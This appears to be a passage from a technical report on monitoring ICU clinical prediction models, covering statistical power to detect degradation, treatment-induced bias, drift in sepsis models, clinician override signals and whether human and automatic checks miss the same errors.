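System A made 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients, so Kopanitsa could estimate its AUROC to within about 0.02. A single ICU has far less to go on. Hanley and McNeil's formula of 1982 gives the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A, based on d deaths and s survivors:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d · s)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

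Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The table is for a hypothetical ICU that has 1,000 admissions and 100 deaths a year and uses a model with a validated AUROC of 0.85. It gives the 95% margin of error and the chance that the hospital would find a statistically significant decline if the AUROC had fallen to 0.80 at the start of the period.

| Data | Deaths | Margin around 0.85 | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.80 |
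|---|---|---|---|
| One ICU, one quarter | 25 | ±0.10 | 20% |
| One ICU, one year | 100 | ±0.05 | 53% |
| One ICU, two years | 200 | ±0.03 | 80% |
| Ten ICUs, one quarter | 250 | ±0.03 | 87% |

After a full year, the hospital has only about an even chance of noticing the degradation. That estimate is optimistic because it treats the validated figure of 0.85 as exact. If the hospital had estimated that figure from its own previous year, the chance would be just over one in four. In the sepsis model built on admissions from 2008 to 2010, drift added about one missed case per 100 patients. At that rate, ten more patients would have gone unflagged by the end of the year.

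Checking calibration takes fewer patients if the error is large. If a well-calibrated model predicts 100 deaths in a year, the actual number will usually be between about 80 and 120. If it predicts 25 in a quarter, the number will usually be between 16 and 34. If the real odds of death fell by 30%, as the odds of transfer apparently did for System A, about 75 patients would die in the year and 19 in a quarter. The annual count would usually reveal the error, but the quarterly count would not. If deaths halved, to 12 or 13 in a quarter, the quarterly count would be enough to reveal it.

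Hospitals can pool their data to detect degradation sooner. Ten similar ICUs using the same model would gather as much data in a quarter as one would in two and a half years. Pooling works well for detecting problems the units share, such as a new disease or a faulty update from the developer, but poorly for a local fault. If the AUROC fell to 0.80 in one of the ten units, the average across them would fall by only 0.005. Hospitals should calculate the AUROC within each unit and then average the results, because ranking patients from different units together would mix the model's accuracy with differences between the units.

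A single ICU could instead monitor a more common outcome. If 30% of patients had an episode of circulatory failure, the margin after one year would be about ±0.03, the same as for deaths after two years. But staff who receive a warning can often prevent such an episode, which creates a different problem.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would collapse, and so would 18 of the other 900. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 collapses. The record then shows that 20 of the 100 alerts were followed by a collapse, instead of 40. If an analyst calculates the AUROC from who was flagged and who collapsed, it drops from 0.81 to 0.72, although the model flagged the same patients.

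For sepsis, the bias can be in the opposite direction, because an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the diagnosis. A hospital may not know which effect is larger.

A constant bias would do little harm to monitoring, because the hospital could still compare one month with the next. The bias becomes dangerous when the staff's response changes. If the staff in this example tire of the alerts and stop responding, 20 more patients collapse, and the AUROC rises from 0.72 back to 0.81. The monitoring chart would then show an improvement just as patients lost the benefit of the model.

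A hospital may also respond to an apparent decline by retraining the model, and this can make the decline real. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 ICU admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked, and set each model to catch 90% of cases. They tested three situations:

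| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff act on a model that predicts death, and the hospital then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Staff act on a kidney-injury model, and the hospital then builds a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Staff act on both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

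Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so these losses mean more false alarms. They probably occur because the retrained model learns from patients who had dangerous signs but survived because the earlier version had prompted staff to treat them, and so it gives those signs too little weight. It then has to flag many more patients to keep catching 90% of deaths.

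The wide ranges reflect the assumptions about staff and treatment, and Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation used simple yes-or-no predictions and no real clinicians, so it is better evidence of how the damage could arise than of how large it would be. Hospitals could also easily overlook that an effective kidney-injury alert can make an unrelated mortality model look worse. This complicates monitoring, because investigating the mortality model alone would not reveal the cause.

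In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has affected. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers also want developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital that will use it. Keeping this record seems more urgent than running the simulations, since most remedies depend on knowing who responded to which prediction.

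### Methods that allow for treatment

One remedy is to score the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it could not have changed their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the CUSUM chart for this purpose. The chart tests whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same rate of events as before. It does not use AUROC, which would be misleading here because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks.

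The result is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information. This condition fails if, for example, a nurse treats a patient because he looks grey, without recording it. The second allows for such unrecorded reasons, as long as the bias they cause stays constant over time.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues varied how much clinicians trusted the model. At the highest level of trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors grew most among high-risk patients, this level of trust substantially delayed the alarm, because few of those patients were left untreated. This could be a serious obstacle in an ICU, where staff treat almost every patient in danger.

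In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded sign just as the model degraded, as they might if they suspected it was failing, and the chance of an alarm dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues designed this case to hide the fault and consider it unlikely in practice. Still, clinicians who protect their patients by working around a failing model may also remove some of the evidence of its failure.

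Randomisation avoids these assumptions. An ICU could not ethically withhold sepsis treatment at random, but it might hide the alert for a random group of patients and leave staff to their usual practice. The outcomes in that group would show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on it. But the sample would be much smaller. If the example ICU hid alerts for a tenth of its patients, a year of data from that group would include about ten deaths, and the margin around an AUROC of 0.85 would be ±0.15.

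*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) proposes using patients from both arms of a randomised trial to recover some of this lost precision. The method first estimates each treated patient's risk without the intervention, and how much the intervention changed it. It then reweights the treated patients to resemble those who would, or would not, have had the event without the intervention, and averages the resulting AUROC with the control group's. In tests on synthetic and real data, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

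The method was designed to compare models rather than detect degradation, and it still requires a trial. Chen and colleagues note that a hospital could also pause the intervention temporarily, but would then have to find other work for the team that delivers it. During a pause, an ICU would also go without correct warnings. None of these methods yet gives a single unit a quick, unbiased measure of accuracy, so signals that don't need outcome labels remain important despite their limits.

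### How fast sepsis models drift

A slow check may be good enough if models decline slowly. Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, studied this in nearly 113,000 patient encounters at four hospitals between 2018 and early 2022. They trained sepsis models on the earlier records, then compared an unchanged model with one that they retrained every few thousand patients. These are the AUROCs of their better type of model at the end of each simulation:

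| What changed | Unchanged model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (July 2020 onwards) | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| No single major event (2021 onwards) | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| The definition of sepsis (2021 onwards) | 0.852 | 0.877 |

The gaps probably overstate the damage from drift, because the retrained model learned from more patients as well as newer ones. Retraining gave mixed results with the other type of model, a neural network. During the pandemic, however, the gap tended to widen at each step while most individual inputs changed little. A monitor that compared inputs one at a time could therefore have missed much of the decline.

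To simulate a change in the definition of sepsis, Rahmani and colleagues switched from Sepsis-1, which relies on signs of inflammation, to an approximation of Sepsis-3, which requires organ failure. The unchanged model ranked patients almost as well under the new definition as a model that had used it from the start (0.852 against 0.853). Most of the trouble came from retraining the model on a mixture of old records with old labels and new records with new labels, which made it perform worse than the unchanged model at most steps. Retraining improved the model only when the researchers relabelled all the old records. They conclude that a new definition may require rebuilding the model completely.

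A change in clinical definitions should be easy to detect, because professional bodies publish new ones, but the hospital has to make sure that whoever maintains the model hears about it. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* notes that Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016 and the first consensus criteria specifically for children in 2024, so a children's ICU may have had to deal with such a change recently.

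Rahmani and colleagues think checking and retraining a sepsis model every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, is probably enough. They worked for Dascena, a company that develops such models, and their preprint covers hospital patients in general. An ICU with 1,000 admissions a year would need at least four years to collect the 4,000 to 6,000 patients they used for each step, so it would have to rely on pooled data or accept much rougher estimates.

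Models used on the same kind of patient can need correction at different rates. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predict surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023, using software that recalibrated a model whenever its calibration slipped. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration kept the mortality and pneumonia models' predicted risks close to the observed rates but did not restore their accuracy. A fixed annual review would have been more frequent than one of these models needed in some years and too late for another.

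There is less evidence for intensive care. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* notes that the calibration of severity scores tends to worsen the longer they are used. But the review of the paediatric ICU database found that none of ten studies reported year-by-year drift, and that they offered no basis for estimating how soon a model would need recalibration.

### Whether clinicians notice sooner

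Clinicians override alerts every day, so their reactions could reveal a fault long before outcome labels do. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults in older alerts that follow fixed rules, all at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A reminder to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal code. A reminder about lead screening for children stopped after somebody edited the rule by mistake. The other two faults produced unwanted alerts. Wright and colleagues concluded that such faults often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect.

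Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, looked for faulty alert rules by studying the comments clinicians typed when they overrode alerts. They examined 120 rules with at least ten comments each and judged 62 of them broken. The number of comments was no better than chance at identifying the broken rules, but a simple search for words that suggested irritation had an AUROC of 0.72. Clinicians had noticed and written down many of the faults, but a hospital that only counted their comments would not have found them.

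Kopanitsa's results on AI systems fit this pattern. In Systems A and B, changes in how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear link with the loss of calibration (standardised associations of −0.07 and −0.06, both of which could be due to chance). Clinicians may not have noticed the decline, or may have responded in ways that the log did not capture. Either way, the override rate would have been a poor warning of the decline. The study did not analyse written comments.

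If doctors overrode recommendations at the rates seen in the Imperial College simulation, even a tenfold rise in unsafe recommendations would raise overrides only from about 30% to 34%. A hospital could usually detect this increase by comparing roughly 1,400 recommendations from before the change with 1,400 from after it. If each patient in a 20-bed unit received four recommendations a day, collecting the later 1,400 would take about two and a half weeks. Detection would take somewhat longer because repeated decisions about one patient tend to be alike.

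That is much faster than waiting for deaths, but a rise of four percentage points could have many other causes, such as a new group of junior doctors, a busy month or a few unusual patients. The override rate is therefore more useful as a reason to read the comments and ask the staff than as a measure of the model's accuracy. Hospitals could make this easier by asking for a short reason with each override, although doctors who have to give one many times a shift may start typing anything just to close the window.

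### Sudden and slow failures

Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual decline, which they call soft failure, from hard failure, in which an abnormal input such as an extreme laboratory value causes a sudden and serious error. Performance can also drop suddenly and stay low, for example after a data connection breaks or software is updated. How soon anyone notices depends on whether the failure is sudden or slow and whether it produces extra alerts or missed cases.

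| Failure | What clinicians would see | Fastest automatic sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in alerts | A disrupted shift | Alert count, within days |
| Sudden loss of alerts | Possibly nothing | Alert count or missing inputs, within days |
| Slow rise in false alarms | More interruptions, which may come to seem normal | Calibration, after months |
| Slow rise in missed cases | Patients who deteriorate without a warning | Review of missed cases, after months |

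The times are rough estimates for a single ICU. Clinicians are most likely to notice a sudden rise in alerts, which led to the Michigan pause within a month of the first COVID-19 admission. Software can detect a sudden stop in alerts more easily than clinicians can. If an ICU averages two alerts a day, three days without any would happen by chance in only about one in 400 three-day periods. Nurses are less likely to remark on three quiet days, particularly if most alerts were false.

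Language models can change suddenly in another way, because a developer may update a model that the hospital uses over the internet. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary variation between attempts, so a hospital would also have to repeat the questions on a single day for comparison. It could then use a fixed set of questions to detect an update within hours, without waiting for patient outcomes.

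Slow growth in missed cases is the most dangerous of these failures and the hardest to see. Suppose the example ICU has 100 cases of sepsis a year, and the share its model misses rises from 30% to 50%. Missed cases would rise from seven or eight a quarter to 12 or 13. After three months, the hospital would have about an even chance of recognising this as more than bad luck. It would take a year to have the same chance of recognising the fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80.

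To find those cases, someone has to determine which patients had sepsis, including those who had neither an alert nor timely tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls for research into methods that need fewer outcome labels, for example by having a person label only the most informative cases. For missed sepsis, these could start with patients who deteriorated unexpectedly, but a clinician would have to read their records and decide whether sepsis was the cause.

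## Do the two checks miss different errors?

A clinician who reads the records of sepsis cases the model missed can also find out whether staff had noticed those patients without its help. The clinician's check adds a lot to the automatic one if staff usually had, but little if they tend to miss the same patients as the model, however accurate the clinician's check looks on its own.

### What a direct test would need

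Researchers would need a set of AI outputs, some correct and some with known errors. They would then compare the automatic check alone, the clinician alone, both together, and no check. The software can check every output, but different clinicians have to assess each case with and without the software's result, because a clinician who has seen a case will remember it. The results with no check show how many errors would otherwise reach patients.

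The most useful result would be a table like this one, which uses 100 invented errors. The doctors in this example have not seen the software's assessment.

| | Doctor caught it | Doctor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software caught it | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Software missed it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The doctors catch 70% of all errors but only eight of the 20 the software misses. The other 12 pass both checks, twice the six expected if the misses were unrelated. If 16 errors passed both checks when doctors could see the software's result, the extra four would suggest that the doctors had read less carefully because the software had already checked.

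Researchers would need a second table for the correct outputs, because missing different errors is not enough to make a check useful. A coin toss would catch about half of the errors that the software misses, and its misses would be unrelated to the software's, but it would also reject about half of the correct outputs.

In this example, a test with 100 errors could show that the two checks' misses are related, but it would narrow the rate at which both miss an error only to between about 7% and 20%.

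Several experiments cover part of this test. Doctors in the Imperial College simulation had no automatic check, and the tests of ClinGuard and AEGIS involved no clinicians' decisions. The trial of traffic-light ratings compared doctors with and without an automatic check, but it took place outside intensive care and had no group in which the ratings alone decided what to accept. The ICU studies below are indirect evidence because most of them compare or combine information from clinicians and models about the same patients, without testing whether either catches the other's mistakes.

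### Doctors and models predicting the same outcome

Combining two predictions helps most when they go wrong on different patients. Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate a patient's risk, both are right on average, and their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has this error variance:

variance of the average = σ² · (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the doctor's and the model's estimates halves the variance of the error if their errors are unrelated. It reduces the variance by only a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and not at all if the correlation is 1. If the combined estimate is clearly better than the doctor's or the model's alone, they probably make different errors.

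The SUPPORT model, which Knaus and colleagues published in 1995, estimates how likely a seriously ill hospital patient is to survive the next 180 days. According to *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, the model's inputs are the patient's diagnosis, age, time in hospital, neurological state and 11 physiological measurements. None of these records what the doctor expects to happen, so a doctor's estimate could add information the model lacks. *Estimating Long-Term Survival of Critically Ill Patients* (2008) cites evidence that adding doctors' intuition to a prognostic model may improve accuracy, but leaves open whether it would improve the paper's own model.

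*Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors with the AKIpredictor in five ICUs at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The AKIpredictor is a set of machine-learning models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Over two months, 43 doctors predicted which patients would develop a moderate or severe injury within a week, without seeing the model's predictions. Of the 252 patients, 30 developed such an injury. The table covers the patients for whom both a doctor and the model made a prediction.

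| Time of prediction | Patients | Doctors' AUROC | Model's AUROC | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 120 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First morning | 187 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| After 24 hours | 89 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

The doctors ranked patients slightly better each time, though chance could explain the differences. They also had newer information than the model, because on average they answered 68 minutes after admission and 140 minutes after the first-morning prediction. The study's definition of injury also favored the doctors, because it included injuries defined by low urine output, whereas the developers had trained the model to predict injuries defined by creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

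Flechet and colleagues then combined the two predictions using logistic regression. The combination ranked patients no better than the doctors alone did, but it was better calibrated, because the doctors tended to overestimate the risk. The same was true among predictions the doctors made with low or medium confidence, where one might have expected the model to help most.

The model may have contributed little even to the improvement in calibration. If the researchers fitted and tested the regression on the same patients, the fitting alone would have brought the doctors' estimates closer to the observed rate. Rescaling those estimates without the model might have improved calibration just as much.

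The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain in ranking, and an AUROC does not show which patients the doctors and the model each missed. On admission, the doctors' yes-or-no predictions identified only 55% of the patients who went on to develop a serious kidney injury. The model would be a valuable second check if it flagged most of the other 45%, but would add almost nothing if it also rated them as safe. Combining the two sets of predictions produced no gain, which suggests that they overlapped, but this is weak evidence because there were so few injuries.

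*Accuracy of clinicians' ability to predict the need for renal replacement therapy*, a multicentre study, further supports the idea that doctors know something the measurements do not show. A model based on the SOFA score, creatinine and urine output predicted which patients with acute kidney injury would need dialysis with an AUROC of 0.73. When the researchers added the doctors' own predictions to the model, these were strongly associated with dialysis, and the three measurements no longer had a significant association with it. But doctors also decide who receives dialysis, and a doctor who expects a patient to need it may be more inclined to start it. Some of the predictions may therefore have reflected what the doctors already intended to do.

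### What nurses notice

Nurses do not usually decide whether a patient receives dialysis, and they spend more time at the bedside than doctors do. *When Nurses Worry* (2025) describes them as well placed to see subtle changes before measurable signs appear. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that would be familiar in an ICU, such as a patient whose blood pressure takes longer than before to recover after a nurse turns him. A worried nurse tends to check on the patient more often and record more. As *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out, colleagues rarely look at these notes.

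CONCERN bases its warnings on this behaviour. Its model uses patterns in nurses' records, including how often and when they make entries, to estimate whether the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's doctors and nurses can see.

Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units (21 of them ICUs) in four American hospitals to show the icon or continue with usual care, covering 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the icon and 0.95% in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the icon units (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher. The researchers think the earlier transfers may have helped patients get treatment in time.

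The trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. Deaths in intensive care after an unexpected transfer there were therefore not counted, and the icon led to more unexpected transfers. This probably does not explain the whole drop in deaths, because after adjusting for group size, the units with the icon had about 130 fewer deaths than expected and only about 60 more transfers.

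The icon's benefit in an ICU is less clear, because the main results combine wards and ICUs, and patients already in intensive care cannot benefit from an earlier transfer there. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it shows that warning staff in this way can help patients, but not that nurses' records contain information missing from the vital signs. A well-designed display of a vital-sign score might have worked too.

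Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, examined that question more directly, using past ICU records from 208 American hospitals. They compared three ways of predicting, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. The first was the modified early warning score, which gives points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and consciousness. The second used only the number of observations nurses recorded over 24 hours, and the third combined the two.

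| | Early warning score | Nurses' recording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 24% | 23% | 28% |
| Flags that were correct | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

In the test samples, about 27 patients in 1,000 deteriorated. At these rates, the combined model would miss about 19 of the 27, only about one fewer than the early warning score, but it would raise between 20 and 30 false alarms instead of nearly 50.

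The comparison with the early warning score is not quite fair, because the score uses fixed points while the researchers fitted the combined model to the data, and some of the gain could come from the fitting. The comparison with the nurses' recording is fairer because the researchers fitted both models. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that vital signs add information to nurses' recording than the reverse. Nurses may also have recorded more because a doctor had ordered closer monitoring or the unit required it, so the number of entries is an imperfect measure of their concern.

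### A score that depends on the nurse

A model like CONCERN cannot serve as an independent check on the nurse whose records it uses. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a nurse overlooks a change, she may record nothing unusual, and CONCERN's icon may stay green, which then seems to confirm her judgement. If she overlooks 30 of 100 deteriorating patients and the model flags only those she has begun to watch more closely, both miss all 30.

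A doctor can still learn something new from the same icon, because the doctor may not know that the nurse is worried. A hospital could reasonably use CONCERN to pass the nurse's worry on to the rest of the team, but the hospital should not treat agreement between the icon and the nurse's opinion as confirmation from two separate checks.

The model can also degrade because of this dependence. If a unit is short of nurses and they make fewer entries, the scores could fall even though the patients are just as ill. A new device that files measurements automatically could raise the scores even though the patients are no sicker. The trial offers some reassurance, because it found a benefit even though it ran during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff.

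### When the pair does worse than the machine

Research outside intensive care shows why different information does not guarantee a better decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis behind the JAMA essay on autonomous AI, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

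Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so the same researchers have repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set, and the pattern is much the same:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

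Only 54 experiments in the newer analysis also tested the AI alone, so the second row rests on far less evidence than the first. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because whichever side did better alone in an experiment may have been lucky.

The averages hide the difference that the essay relied on. Against the better of the two alone, g in the 2024 analysis was +0.46 when that was the person and −0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research project, in which an AI of equal accuracy helped the same kind of participants:

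| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the errors had been unrelated, the people and the AI would both have been wrong on about 5% of the birds and 12% of the reviews. Someone who always knew which answer to trust could then have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Participants came fairly close to that accuracy on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when the AI is right.

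The American experiment on sepsis treatment fits this pattern, because ICU physicians chose much better treatments than the weak model recommended. The pattern also suggests that a clinician's check becomes more useful as a model degrades and the clinician becomes more accurate than the model. But the meta-analysis compares separate experiments and did not follow people whose AI got worse while they were using it. Those people might keep trusting it.

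In medicine, the best-known example of a doctor and a model together doing worse than the model alone is a trial from late 2023, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

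This result does not show that doctors saw the model's correct answers and rejected them. Some doctors may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did when they ran it alone, and so received different answers. A higher average score also does not mean that the model was right wherever the doctors were wrong. The researchers would have to compare the errors case by case to establish that.

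Newer clinical evidence is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published up to June 2025. In the two that measured overall diagnostic and management scores, clinicians scored nearly five percentage points higher with a model, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. Studies that also tested the model alone did not consistently find that clinician and model did better together. Documentation quality improved, but roughly 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors despite clinicians' involvement.

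### Why both checks fail together

The simplest reason for both checks to miss the same error is a fault in the record. Suppose a nurse takes blood from an arm with a running drip, and the fluid dilutes the sample. The model receives a falsely low creatinine, a second program finds the value within the normal range, and a doctor reading the chart concludes that the kidneys are healthy. The error can get through even if both programs work correctly and the doctor reads the chart correctly. The doctor is more likely to catch it if she knows how the nurse took the sample, or if she notices that the patient has passed very little urine.

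A clinician who has already seen the AI's answer may also repeat its mistake, as can happen when someone double-checks a drug dose after being told the expected answer. Flechet and colleagues avoided this by not showing the doctors the model's predictions.

A second model may share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data. In the 2026 meta-analysis, models from OpenAI selected the papers and extracted the results, and a model from Anthropic audited samples of their work. The auditing model agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions on whether to include a paper. Vaccaro and colleagues also reviewed samples themselves, but describe those checks as small. They warn that the agreement between models does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may still make similar errors. Their warning does not show how often such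 errors occur.

A heavy workload can weaken both checks at once. On a busy night, nurses may enter measurements late, leaving the software with less data, and doctors have less time to examine patients. Suppose each check misses 10% of errors on quiet shifts and 50% on busy ones, and that half of all errors occur on each kind of shift. Each check then misses 30% on average. Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of shift, 13% of errors get past both, compared with the 9% a hospital would expect from multiplying the averages. Nearly all of these joint misses happen on busy shifts, when staff are least able to deal with the consequences.

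The four-arm test would miss some shared failures, because the researchers would not recognise them as errors. Flechet and colleagues describe creatinine and urine output as late and unspecific signs of kidney damage, but doctors use both to define acute kidney injury. If kidney damage never changed either measurement enough to meet that definition, the researchers would record no injury, and they would mark the doctor and the model correct if both had called the patient safe.

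### Keeping the checks apart

Asking clinicians to judge first removes one source of shared error, and it seems feasible for at least some decisions. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, a student, a nurse and a doctor at a Dutch teaching hospital independently predicted whether ICU patients would die, all within three hours of admission. On average, the student predicted mortality of 11%, the nurse 15% and the doctor 17%. The clinician's judgement therefore depends on whom the hospital asks, although these differences do not show who was right.

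Forming a judgment before seeing the model's output does not help if the clinician uses the same faulty record as the model. A doctor who reviews cases from an office may be uninfluenced by the model's output but still depend on all of its data, so the clinician also needs to examine the patient. This matters most when the AI raises no alarm, because an alarm already gives staff a reason to go to the bedside.

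The automatic check can also use a different source. For example, a program could compare the blood pressure in the record with the signal straight from the bedside monitor, or check a drug dose against the pump delivering it. Such a program might be much simpler than the model it checks, which can be an advantage because a fixed rule does not learn the same misleading patterns from past patients. It can still receive the same faulty data, however.

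A less accurate second check may even be worth accepting if it misses different errors from the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors let 12% through if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Replacing one of them with an independent check that misses 35% would cut this to 7%. The hospital would still have to compare how many correct outputs each second check rejects.

Dividing the work, as Rajpurkar and Topol proposed for radiology, might also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In an ICU, the software could look for missing data and impossible values while the doctor decides whether the recommendation suits the patient, but then neither would check the other's part.

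A hospital could test whether any of these measures reduced its joint misses by recording the clinician's first judgement, the automatic result and the outcome for the same patients. But it would be hard to find enough errors. The study's patients in the five Leuven ICUs had 30 serious kidney injuries in two months. If a model missed a fifth of them, the units would have six missed cases and would need nearly three years to collect 100. Ten hospitals of that size could collect 100 in under four months, if they agreed on what counts as an error and kept the clinicians' first judgements separate from the AI's.
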